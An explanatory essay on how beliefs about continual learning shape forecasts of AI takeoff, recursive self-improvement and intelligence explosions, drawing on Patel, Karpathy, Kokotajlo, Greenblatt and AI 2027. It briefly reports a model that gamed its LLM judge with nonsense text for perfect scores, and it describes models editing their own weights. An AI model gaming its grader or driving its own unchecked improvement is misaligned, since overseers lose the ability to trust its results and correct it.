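# How expectations about continual learning affect forecasts of AI takeoff and recursive self-improvement

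## What continual learning is and why forecasters care about it

Continual learning means that an AI system keeps improving from experience after its release, retains what it learns, and doesn't lose its earlier abilities. People learn this way throughout their working lives. Developers stop training most AI models before release, so the models either don't learn this way or do so only by keeping notes. Some forecasters see the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle to AI that can hold down a job. Others expect AI to speed up AI research with or without it, and still others think a good enough version already exists or soon will. These beliefs lead to different forecasts of how fast AI will progress and how likely it is to start improving itself.

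### From training to release and replacement

The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. The developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights a little at a time until it predicts the next piece of text well. People then rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The developer also uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer.

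Then the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, conversations with users don't change the model. The company may collect feedback from them, but it goes into the next version, which replaces the old one some months later. The paper's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose training ended in January. Its training data includes nothing about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times.

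Models do better within a single session, where they adapt to the text in front of them without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview show about AI, described it in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he writes an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs are bad. He rewrites one and shows the model the result, and its next suggestions are often good. The model loses what it learned about his style when the session ends, and he starts again the next day.

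Products with a "memory" partly make up for this limitation. They save facts from earlier chats in a separate store and add them to the model's input when they seem relevant. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news feature, compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

An obvious remedy would be to keep training the model on its conversations. But networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so changing them to fit new material disturbs what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and large language models still have the problem.

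Subramani and Arike, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, put an informal definition to the AI safety researchers they surveyed. It concerns agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. An agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it

- takes on lasting updates while people are using it,
- turns those updates into new abilities efficiently, and
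- avoids catastrophic forgetting of what it could do before.

The requirement that updates persist rules out ordinary in-context learning, though a session that ran for months might qualify. Efficiency here mostly means sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. A system that needed ten thousand corrections to stop making an error would be learning, but too slowly to be useful to an employer. Losing an update when a new session starts is a failure of persistence, whereas catastrophic forgetting happens when new learning overwrites something older. Subramani and Arike treat only the presence of lasting updates as more or less a yes-or-no matter. The other requirements are matters of degree, so anyone who talks of "solving" continual learning has to choose a threshold, and people choose very different ones.

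### What people call solving it

At least five things go by that name. They run roughly from the least change to current practice to the most.

1. *Notes and memory files.* The agent writes down what it learned, or turns it into a written skill (a set of instructions for a kind of task), and reads it back later. Coding assistants already do this. Users can inspect a note and delete a bad one. The limit is that a note helps only if the model finds it and has the ability to act on it. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, a newsletter for people who build AI applications, observes that better prompts and workflows cannot supply abilities the model lacks.

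2. *Very long contexts.* Here the whole record of the work stays in front of the model, so nothing depends on a summary. Summaries do lose things. Patel found that Claude Code, a coding assistant, would often reverse an optimisation he and it had worked out together, because the reason for it had dropped out when the program condensed the session.

3. *Weight updates for one user.* The developer trains a small set of extra weights on one customer's material and leaves the main model alone. Transformer likens the extra weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for modest changes and would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. What the system learns stays with that customer.

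4. *Updates pooled into a shared model.* The experience of many copies, working for many customers, goes into one set of weights that all of them use. A lesson from an accounting firm on Monday could be available to every other accounting firm on Tuesday. Copies could also pool written notes, so pooling does not strictly require a change of weights, but most people who talk about pooled learning have weights in mind.

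5. *A model that sets its own training tasks.* Given some loose feedback ("the pacing is off"), the model works out which skill it lacks, invents practice problems with checkable answers and trains on them. Patel raises this possibility and doubts that it would be easy. Early research points this way: in SEAL, a system that The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions as a forerunner, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would also require a system to gather its own data from new experience and to figure out what problem it is trying to solve.

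Notes and long contexts are forms of context-based continual learning, which carries experience forward as text without changing the weights. Weight-based continual learning changes the weights after release. A self-training model could practise on behalf of one user or all users, so the list isn't strictly ordered.

Two forecasters who give the same year for "continual learning solved" may be predicting different things. One may mean an assistant whose notes are so good that a client never has to repeat an instruction, which would be a better product but need not change anyone's view of how fast AI will progress. The other may mean a shared model that learns every night from what a million copies did that day, which might change the economy. Two people whose dates are a decade apart may also expect the same events but apply the word "solved" to different ones.

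This confusion appears in published work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory features and document retrieval. Subramani and Arike count the instruction files that coding agents keep as an early form of continual learning, but two comments in their survey took the definition to require weight changes. In a later piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds that progress within any one meaning is likely to be gradual. GPT-3, the 2020 model that made in-context learning famous, did not "solve" it, and developers are still improving it.

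### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Forecasters disagree about how fast it will be, and most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the idea more precise by defining self-improvement as recursive when it increases the system's capacity to improve, in addition to its performance at tasks.

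The current debate has two versions of such an explosion. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, training methods and data. These produce more capable AI systems, which find further improvements, all on a fixed stock of computer chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) weighs two opposing effects in this case. More capable AI systems speed up research, but each discovery takes more effort than the last because researchers make the easy ones first. Progress accelerates only if the systems improve faster than discoveries get harder.

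Patel describes the other version, which he calls a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. Many copies of an AI spread through the economy, learn on the job as people do and pool what they learn, until in effect one system is learning every job at once. This could happen without anyone discovering a better algorithm, but it requires very capable continual learning pooled across copies, which the software-only version does not appear to need.

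It is easy to run continual learning and recursive self-improvement together, since both describe a system that gets better over time. A little notation helps. Let $\theta_t$ stand for what the system can do at time $t$, let $e_t$ be its experience, and let $\varphi_t$ be the procedure that turns experience into improvement:

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, e_t; \varphi_t)$$

Continual learning means that $\theta$ improves with experience and keeps its gains. This can happen while the learning procedure $\varphi$ stays fixed ($\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$), which *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, calls fixed-process learning. Recursion begins when the system revises $\varphi$ and then learns with the revised version. A robot that grasps cups better after a week of practice has improved $\theta$. If it also found a better way to practise, and picks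 up the next skill faster as a result, it has improved $\varphi$. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers the same test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

Continual learning in the research literature is usually not recursive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that designers, rather than the system, usually choose the update rules and the protections against forgetting. A CodeBot could learn every convention of every team it worked for without recursively improving itself, if it learned by a rule that its developers wrote once and never changed.

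The reverse case, recursive improvement without continual learning, matters more for forecasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement can happen across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. For example, a model with frozen weights could help design its successor. The developer would train the successor, freeze it and use it to help design the next model. Each generation would make the next easier to build, even though no model learns from its own deployment.

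A system can even alter its own weights and achieve neither. The Rio Times reported on a November 2026 preprint in which an openly available model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains never stacked. (The preprint had not passed peer review, and the newspaper found no independent replication.)

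Gradient Flow concludes that a system can have either property without the other, and that seems right, with two qualifications. First, an automated research operation would keep code, results and written lessons from one month to the next, which already counts as context-based continual learning on the broad definition. So "without continual learning" has to mean something like "without weight-based learning, or anything as good as what a person picks up on the job". Second, some people build continual learning into their definition of self-improvement. Yang (2026), in a Stanford dissertation, defines a continually self-improving AI by three properties: it keeps acquiring knowledge in its weights without catastrophic forgetting, it generates training material that takes it beyond what human material provides, and it designs its own learning algorithm. Self-improvement in this sense requires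 continual learning by definition, but that doesn't tell us whether frozen models could build their successors.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu et al., 2026) finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It finds no demonstration of improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Three routes into a takeoff forecast

If the two are separate, continual learning can affect a takeoff forecast only through some specific mechanism. There are three possible mechanisms, and a forecaster can accept one while rejecting the others.

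Continual learning may remove an obstacle to automating jobs, including AI research. A new employee is often of limited use in the first week and very valuable after six months. If frozen weights keep an AI at the level of a first-week employee, employers can give it tasks but not whole jobs. Subramani and Arike note that AI agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any person, yet have not become as good as capable humans at carrying research through from start to finish. If automation depends on continual learning, then when continual learning arrives largely determines when automation happens. Forecasters often use the automated coder as a milestone, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. If AI can reach that point with frozen weights, the lack of continual learning is a smaller obstacle than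 it looks, at least in the part of the economy that builds AI.

Continual learning may also shorten the improvement loop. Forethought lists the months it can take to train each new generation among the main factors that could slow a software-only explosion. If developers could update a model daily instead of training a replacement, each pass through the loop would take much less time. It is less clear whether progress would speed up by as much. If one pass multiplies research ability by $g$ and takes time $T$, the growth rate is $\ln g / T$. If thirty daily updates together achieved only what one monthly update did, the growth rate would not change.

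Finally, continual learning may turn deployment into training. At present, a model's paid work earns money and provides some feedback for the next version. With pooled updates, the work itself would improve the model. A better model would win more work, which would give it more to learn from. This feedback loop would drive the broadly deployed explosion, and it could run without any AI researchers involved. It depends on whether lessons from one job help with another, and on the resources needed to learn them.

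Forecasters disagree about which of these routes matters and which kind of continual learning each requires. The underlying question is whether AI has to learn on the job before it can take over the work of improving AI, or whether models with fixed weights can take over that work first and produce continual learning along the way.

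## The view that continual learning is the main obstacle and is years away

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI won't take over most office jobs until it can learn them the way an employee does, which he expects to take years. He made this argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any knowledge work a person can, though Patel later suggested a threshold of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By June 2025, he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at tidying up transcripts, picking clips to post and helping draft essays, but it mattered more to him that the rating never rose. He still paid a person to do the transcripts because the models forgot his preferences between sessions.

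Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He thinks users of language models are in this teacher's position because they can only improve the written instructions.

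The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel expects written summaries to be brittle "outside of software engineering", which he calls very text-based. This concession matters for takeoff forecasts because much of AI research is software engineering. Written notes might work fairly well for AI research even if they are inadequate for podcast editing.

He also argues more broadly that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, look into their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, rather than because of their raw intelligence. His editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their job. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher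 at the AI company Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could automate such work within five years by collecting data on each task.

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives two dates on which he would take an even bet:

- *2028:* AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes emailing people for missing invoices.
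- *2032:* AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An AI video editor would, after six months, understand his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

He reached the first date by comparing AI's use of computers in 2025 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which came four years before GPT-4. For the second, he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, but he reasoned that seven years is a long time, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Both estimates rest on rules of thumb, and he says his probability distributions are very wide. He considers superintelligence in 2028 plausible.

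Patel also thinks the chance of AGI in any given year would fall after 2030. Developers have been increasing the computing power behind their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, which he thinks they can't keep up beyond that date. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. So if continual learning doesn't arrive around 2032, it may not arrive soon afterwards either, and the world could look fairly normal into the 2040s.

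### Should companies train AI one skill at a time?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues against people who expect AGI soon and also put their hopes in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. AI companies buy training environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, because people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need. He also argues that AGI isn't near if models won't soon be able to learn this way.

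Robotics is his clearest example. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training and do useful work with them, so he argues that the hardware is good enough and that a human-like learner in place of the operator would largely solve robotics. Companies don't have such a learner, so they go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

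Patel's office version of the argument comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that they could, but he argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline to identify macrophages in slides prepared this particular lab's way, then another for the lab's next small task, and so on. Employers value human workers partly because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task they do.

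Patel considers the objection that training a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again at every company. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that people underestimate how much of a job requires skills that are specific to one company and context and that change from day to day.

A rough inequality shows what each side needs. Let $c$ be the cost of building the training for a skill, $v$ what the skill is worth in one workplace, and $n$ the number of workplaces that need it. Central training pays when

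$$nv > c$$

$n$ is in the millions for using a browser and 1 for recognising macrophages on one lab's slides. Patel's conclusion follows if most jobs depend on skills with a small $n$ and if $c$ stays high. He supports the first condition with examples but doesn't measure it. The second could fail if models became good at setting up their own practice, because then even a skill that only one lab needs would be worth training.

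Patel also infers from the companies' spending that they expect models to go on learning poorly, because they are paying to teach models skills, such as PowerPoint, that automating AI research doesn't require. This argument seems weaker, since a company that expected a human-like learner in three years could still want to sell a model that makes good slides in the meantime. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay similarly said that OpenAI's hiring of Wall Street staff to produce training data might only show that it wanted specialised products for high-paying customers.

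Another reader asked whether training on many separate skills might itself produce a model that learns new ones quickly, just as training on varied text produced in-context learning. If so, training models to use Excel is neither pointless nor a sign that AGI is far off. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. If they do, and the effect grows with scale, Patel is wrong that such training must be one or the other, though the reader added that Patel's dates might still be right.

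Patel also considers the reply that companies need only train an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, answers that such systems need only speed up the ordinary course of research.

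### Slow now, fast later

Patel calls himself moderately bearish on AI in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. Both views come from AI's lack of continual learning, which he thinks limits it to doing pieces of jobs. Once AI can learn continually, it could do whole jobs, and a broadly deployed intelligence explosion could begin.

He also expects companies to adopt such AI quickly, and he doesn't accept slow adoption as the explanation for AI's limited use so far. He borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, so AI with the same abilities should too. An AI employee could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring would also be less risky, because an employer could copy a worker that had already proved good.

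The December essay also gives an argument for the same pattern that doesn't depend on continual learning. In knowledge work, the best people produce a very large share of the value. Copies of one model are all about equally capable, so a model that matches the median worker adds less value than that comparison suggests. Once a model matches the best workers, every copy does, and people used to disappointing results will underestimate what follows.

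It is less clear how sudden the change would be. In June, Patel wrote of a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once someone solves continual learning, but he also expected a broken early version first and plenty of warning. By December he put more emphasis on gradual progress. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress, as GPT-3 did for in-context learning. Reaching the human level, he wrote, might take another 5 to 10 years. Counted from the December essay, that is about the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, which includes his even-odds date of 2032. By 2030 he expected significant progress and AI companies earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work.

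He concludes mainly that if continual learning arrives gradually, no single company will get far ahead. If a complete solution appeared suddenly, the company that had it would win outright. But if the first version is poor, rivals can work out how it operates and improve on it. Chat users and synthetic data (training material that models write) were both supposed to give one company a self-reinforcing advantage, but competition has become fiercer. This argument concerns who benefits more than how fast AI as a whole would progress, since several companies could improve quickly together.

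### The same obstacle with different takeoffs

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, gave a similar forecast in October 2025. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he expected AI agents to take about a decade to work like an employee or an intern. Fortune (2025) reported this as AGI being at least a decade away, but he had been asked about agents. He listed the lack of continual learning as one obstacle, along with too little intelligence and trouble operating a computer. He based the estimate on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field and on his sense that the problems were tractable but difficult.

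He suggested that a person fills up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils part of it into lasting changes during sleep. Language models have no such phase. A model might review what happened, write practice material about it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user.

A model's own writing is hard to train on because it is much less varied than it looks. When ChatGPT is asked for a joke several times, he said, it produces only about three different ones. When a model is asked to reflect on a book chapter ten times, the reflections are nearly the same. Each one looks fine, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse. This is a better reason for caution than the round number, because it explains how training a model on its own reflections could fail. Transformer quoted him as saying that the field was "three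 or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning, but in the interview he was speaking more loosely, about the changes that training algorithms still need.

Karpathy and Patel roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree completely about what will follow. Karpathy doesn't expect an explosion at the end of the decade. Programmers have been building tools that speed up programming since the first compilers, so he sees recursive self-improvement as a continuation of that work. Computers and mobile phones had no visible effect on GDP growth, and he expects it to stay at about 2% a year with AI. Patel objected that true AGI would be labour itself, and that billions of extra workers aren't comparable to a better tool. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, found Karpathy's position indefensible, in part because it denies the premise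 that AGI has arrived. That seems a fair criticism if AGI means a full substitute for human workers, but a weaker one if AI spreads through the economy one partial ability at a time, as Karpathy expects.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, told Patel in November 2025 that Patel's emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He therefore imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and that current methods would make some progress and then "peter out".

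Sutskever argues that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, which might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. It had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming, yet they learn those reliably too. He infers that people have a better general learning method than current AI, and that machines could have one as well. He allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make this harder to achieve. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a new age of research to follow. His forecast of 5 to 20 years depends on an undiscovered idea, so it could hardly be narrower. He declined to describe the ideas he favours. His company, Safe Superintelligence, exists to pursue a different approach from its rivals,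 so his view of current methods also supports his business.

His view of takeoff is closer to Patel's than to Karpathy's. He thinks very rapid economic growth is possible once fast learners spread through the economy, but he wouldn't predict how rapid, because the world is big and parts of it move slowly.

### A different design

Byrnes goes further and doubts that current training can produce this kind of learning at all. His *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* makes what he calls a narrow point about imitation learning, which means training a model to copy what people write or do. A model can learn to play like a chess player as she is today, but this doesn't give it whatever will make her a better player over the next ten years. He thinks a longer context doesn't help, because the right continuation lies far outside anything the trained network would produce.

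Byrnes leaves open whether a developer could add continual learning to a language model anyway. If it worked, he says, the learning would come from ordinary code that gathers data and runs training in a loop, not from imitation. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

Byrnes himself expects the decisive advance to come from a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm more like the brain's. Brains keep learning throughout life, so an AI that worked the same way would learn continually by design. He infers from this that takeoff would be sudden, because finding the algorithm is the hard part, and little further research may then separate an unimpressive prototype from superintelligence. In that case, the economy would not get the years of poor early versions that Patel expects. Because nobody has yet found the algorithm, the forecast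 is much more informative about the speed of takeoff than about its date.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also wants a different design but is more hopeful about the methods. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. So a person can think language models lack something essential without thinking it is far away.

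### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also had a date of roughly 2032 for things "going crazy". But in his reply to Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. His best guess is that people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, sometimes because a colleague told them and sometimes because they looked at the result themselves. An AI could do the same. It would currently do worse for two reasons, which he considers matters of degree:

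- *Self-checking.* The learner has to judge its own work correctly, and the judgement has to hold up when the learner is trying to score well on it.
- *Sample efficiency.* People learn more from each attempt, partly because they work out what made it succeed or fail.

Karpathy's interview has examples of both. He described a model that trained on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Its scores suddenly became perfect because it was writing "dhdhdhdh", nonsense that the judge rated at 100%. On sample efficiency, he explained that a model may make a hundred attempts at a problem, and training then strengthens every step of the successful ones, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would go back over the solution and keep the good parts.

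If Greenblatt is right, on-the-job learning can improve steadily as these two abilities improve, with no need for a new kind of AI. That could still take a long time, since the improvement needed may be very large. But his view challenges Patel's assumption about cost. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that an AI could run the process itself. Companies hadn't turned this process into an easy-to-use product.

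He also doubted that the inability to learn on the job was the main limit on most tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents did worse at programming than people who had only three hours. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so something else must have limited the agents. He suggested that they were often confused or bad at acting as agents.

His last point concerns what human-level learning would mean. He puts the computing a brain does in a lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expects AI training runs of $10^{27}$ soon:

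$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, using as much computing as a brain uses, could fit more than three thousand lifetimes of learning into one training run, so it would soon surpass the human level. Greenblatt concludes that AI will probably reach other milestones first, including automating AI research, by using far more data and computing to make up for poor sample efficiency. He adds that if efficient learning needs much more computing than a brain uses, the rapid rise Patel expects could be slower.

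### What changed in 2026

Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. In October 2025 he had told Patel that they were of little use on his own unusual code. He said this was part of why his timelines were long, because building better AI means writing code nobody has written before. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he still did about 80% of his coding by hand in November, and that agents did 80% of it by December. He said they still made the conceptual mistakes of a hasty junior developer and built on wrong assumptions without checking them. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February 2026 he attributed the change to better models that could stay on task for longer.

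He didn't credit continual learning. That counts against treating it as the main obstacle in programming, though other jobs may differ. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October 2026 he was saying that advanced AI could do in weeks what might have taken experienced specialists years, and that a small group of professionals felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He added that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit.

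Karpathy's estimate of a decade rests partly on his experience of how predictions in the field turn out, and he thought the industry was over-predicting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that most groups, including AI experts, had expected slower progress. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. These forecasts were about AI progress in general, so they don't show that continual learning is close, but they do weaken the case for adding years to every prediction.

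Patel returned to timing on 27 November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines. In his introduction, Patel gives their estimates of the probability that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo's is above 50%, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts it at around 20%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on.

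## The view that automated AI research comes first and brings continual learning with it

Kokotajlo and Patel agreed on much in June 2025 too. Replying to Patel's essay that month, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median date for an intelligence explosion, which put the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding an AI company needs, at about early 2028. He thought such an AI would be roughly as capable as the AI tax preparer that Patel gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. They seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn on the job as well as people do. Patel gave even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

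Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up the research needed for continual learning, though he didn't claim to know an easier way to build it. Better algorithms would arrive sooner once AI could do the coding, and sooner still once it took over the rest of AI research. An advance that feels as if it should take until 2032 would therefore follow the superhuman coder later that same year.

His date for continual learning thus follows from his date for automated coding and should move with it. In December 2025 he still expected this sequence but thought it would take longer. By the time his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder (a similar but slightly weaker milestone) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast for continual learning is probably better summarized as "within about a year of automated coding"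 than as any calendar date.

He gave a second version of the argument in a comment on Patel's December essay. In his example, continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace of research, but a few years from now AI can do basically all the coding and is pretty good at analysing experiments and suggesting new ones. The remaining 5 to 15 years of work might then take only 1 to 3 years.

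### What a speed-up does to a date

Both versions treat continual learning as a fixed amount of research, measured in years of work at today's pace. Let $W$ be that amount and $s(t)$ the speed of research relative to today. The work finishes at the time $T$ when

$$\int_0^T s(t)\,dt = W$$

The figures below are illustrations for ten years of work and not anyone's forecast.

| Speed of research relative to today | Time to do ten years of work |
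| --- | --- |
| 1.2 times, constant | 8.3 years |
| 5 times, constant | 2 years |
| 1.5 times at first, doubling every year | about 2.5 years |

The last row comes from solving $1.5\,(2^T - 1)/\ln 2 = 10$. After two and a half years, research would run at more than eight times today's pace. A speed-up that starts small and keeps doubling brings the date forward almost as much as a constant fivefold speed-up, though a small constant speed-up barely changes it.

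In mid-2025, Patel's date was about seven years away and Kokotajlo's about three and a half, so research running about twice as fast on average would account for the whole gap. The speed-up could also come suddenly. If research ran at its ordinary pace until February 2028 and at five times that pace afterwards, it would complete seven years of work by the end of 2028. That fits Kokotajlo's story, in which most of the change comes in the months after the superhuman coder arrives.

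His December numbers also imply a fivefold speed-up, since 5 years become 1 and 15 become 3. But when the speed-up starts matters as much as its size. If it starts after 5 years, 10 years of work takes 6 years and 20 years of work takes 8. The same late start would change Patel's December estimate for human-level continual learning from 5 to 10 years to 5 to 6 years. Automated research therefore does little to shorten the forecasts of people who already think continual learning is fairly close, unless the automation comes soon.

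It may also be wrong to treat $W$ as fixed. If the missing piece is an idea nobody has had, running ten times as many experiments may not bring it ten times sooner. If it instead depends on more computing power, AI coders don't help much, because they don't build chip factories.

### Daily updates, then a better method

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a month-by-month version of this scenario, set at an imaginary company called OpenBrain. Continual learning arrives gradually. In late 2025 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1, which the company often updates with more data or partly retrains to fix a weakness, so it no longer makes much sense to call its training finished. By early 2026 AI assistance has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster.

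In January 2027, OpenBrain begins training Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning, and each day it switches to a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Algorithmic progress is now three times as fast as it would be without AI. This is an unusual kind of continual learning because OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2, so the training data comes from the model itself, a growing set of practice tasks, and people paid to record themselves doing long tasks. In his June comment, Kokotajlo said that an increasing share of the data at this stage would come from real work, and he called the early version "janky".

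The better methods come in March, when thousands of copies of Agent-2 help with the research. One discovery lets a model keep its thoughts and memories as long lists of numbers, which hold far more than written notes. The other makes learning from hard problems more efficient. The company lets the model think for a long time, or runs many copies together, and keeps the best answers. It then trains the model to reach those answers quickly and repeats the process with the improved model.

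The result is Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress rises only to four times its normal speed, because experiments still take time and computing power, and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. By June, algorithmic progress is ten times its normal speed. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs and keeps updating the model it has.

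In September the automated researchers narrow the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people. The new model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, but it still uses computing about 4,000 times less efficiently than the human brain. So in this scenario, AI surpasses human researchers before it learns as efficiently as they do.

AI 2027 treats 2027 as the single most likely year, though its median dates were somewhat later, and it describes its forecasts as much less grounded after 2026. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This is a respectable result, but it tests only the forecast of coding automation, not the forecast of continual learning, because the period it covers ends before Agent-2's daily updates begin.

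### A company that learns as a body

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) repeats his argument that written notes can't replace learning from experience. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about notes, provided that training on enough varied tasks produces agents that can work out new situations as they go. But his argument doesn't depend on notes working this well. In his December comment, he asks readers to consider the whole population of agents inside a company rather than a single agent.

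Such a population could run its own training. Some agents would examine records of past work and talk to customers, and might find that the company was losing business because its models lacked a certain skill. Others would build practice tasks for that skill, which would take thousands of human engineers to do. The company would train on the tasks and update the weights, so every copy would have the skill even though no individual copy had learned quickly.

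Kokotajlo assumes that the population would still need perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person. It could also have tens of thousands of copies collecting data at once. If a person needs time $t$ to learn a skill, the population uses $k$ times as much experience, and $N$ copies gather it in parallel, then collecting it takes about

$$\frac{k\,t}{N}$$

With $k = 1{,}000$ and, for illustration, $N = 20{,}000$, the population would need about nine days of data collection to learn a skill that takes a person six months, plus the time to build the tasks and train. It would learn the skill much sooner than a person, despite learning much less from each example.

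This partly answers Patel's example of the macrophages, since a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides could become much cheaper if AI built it.

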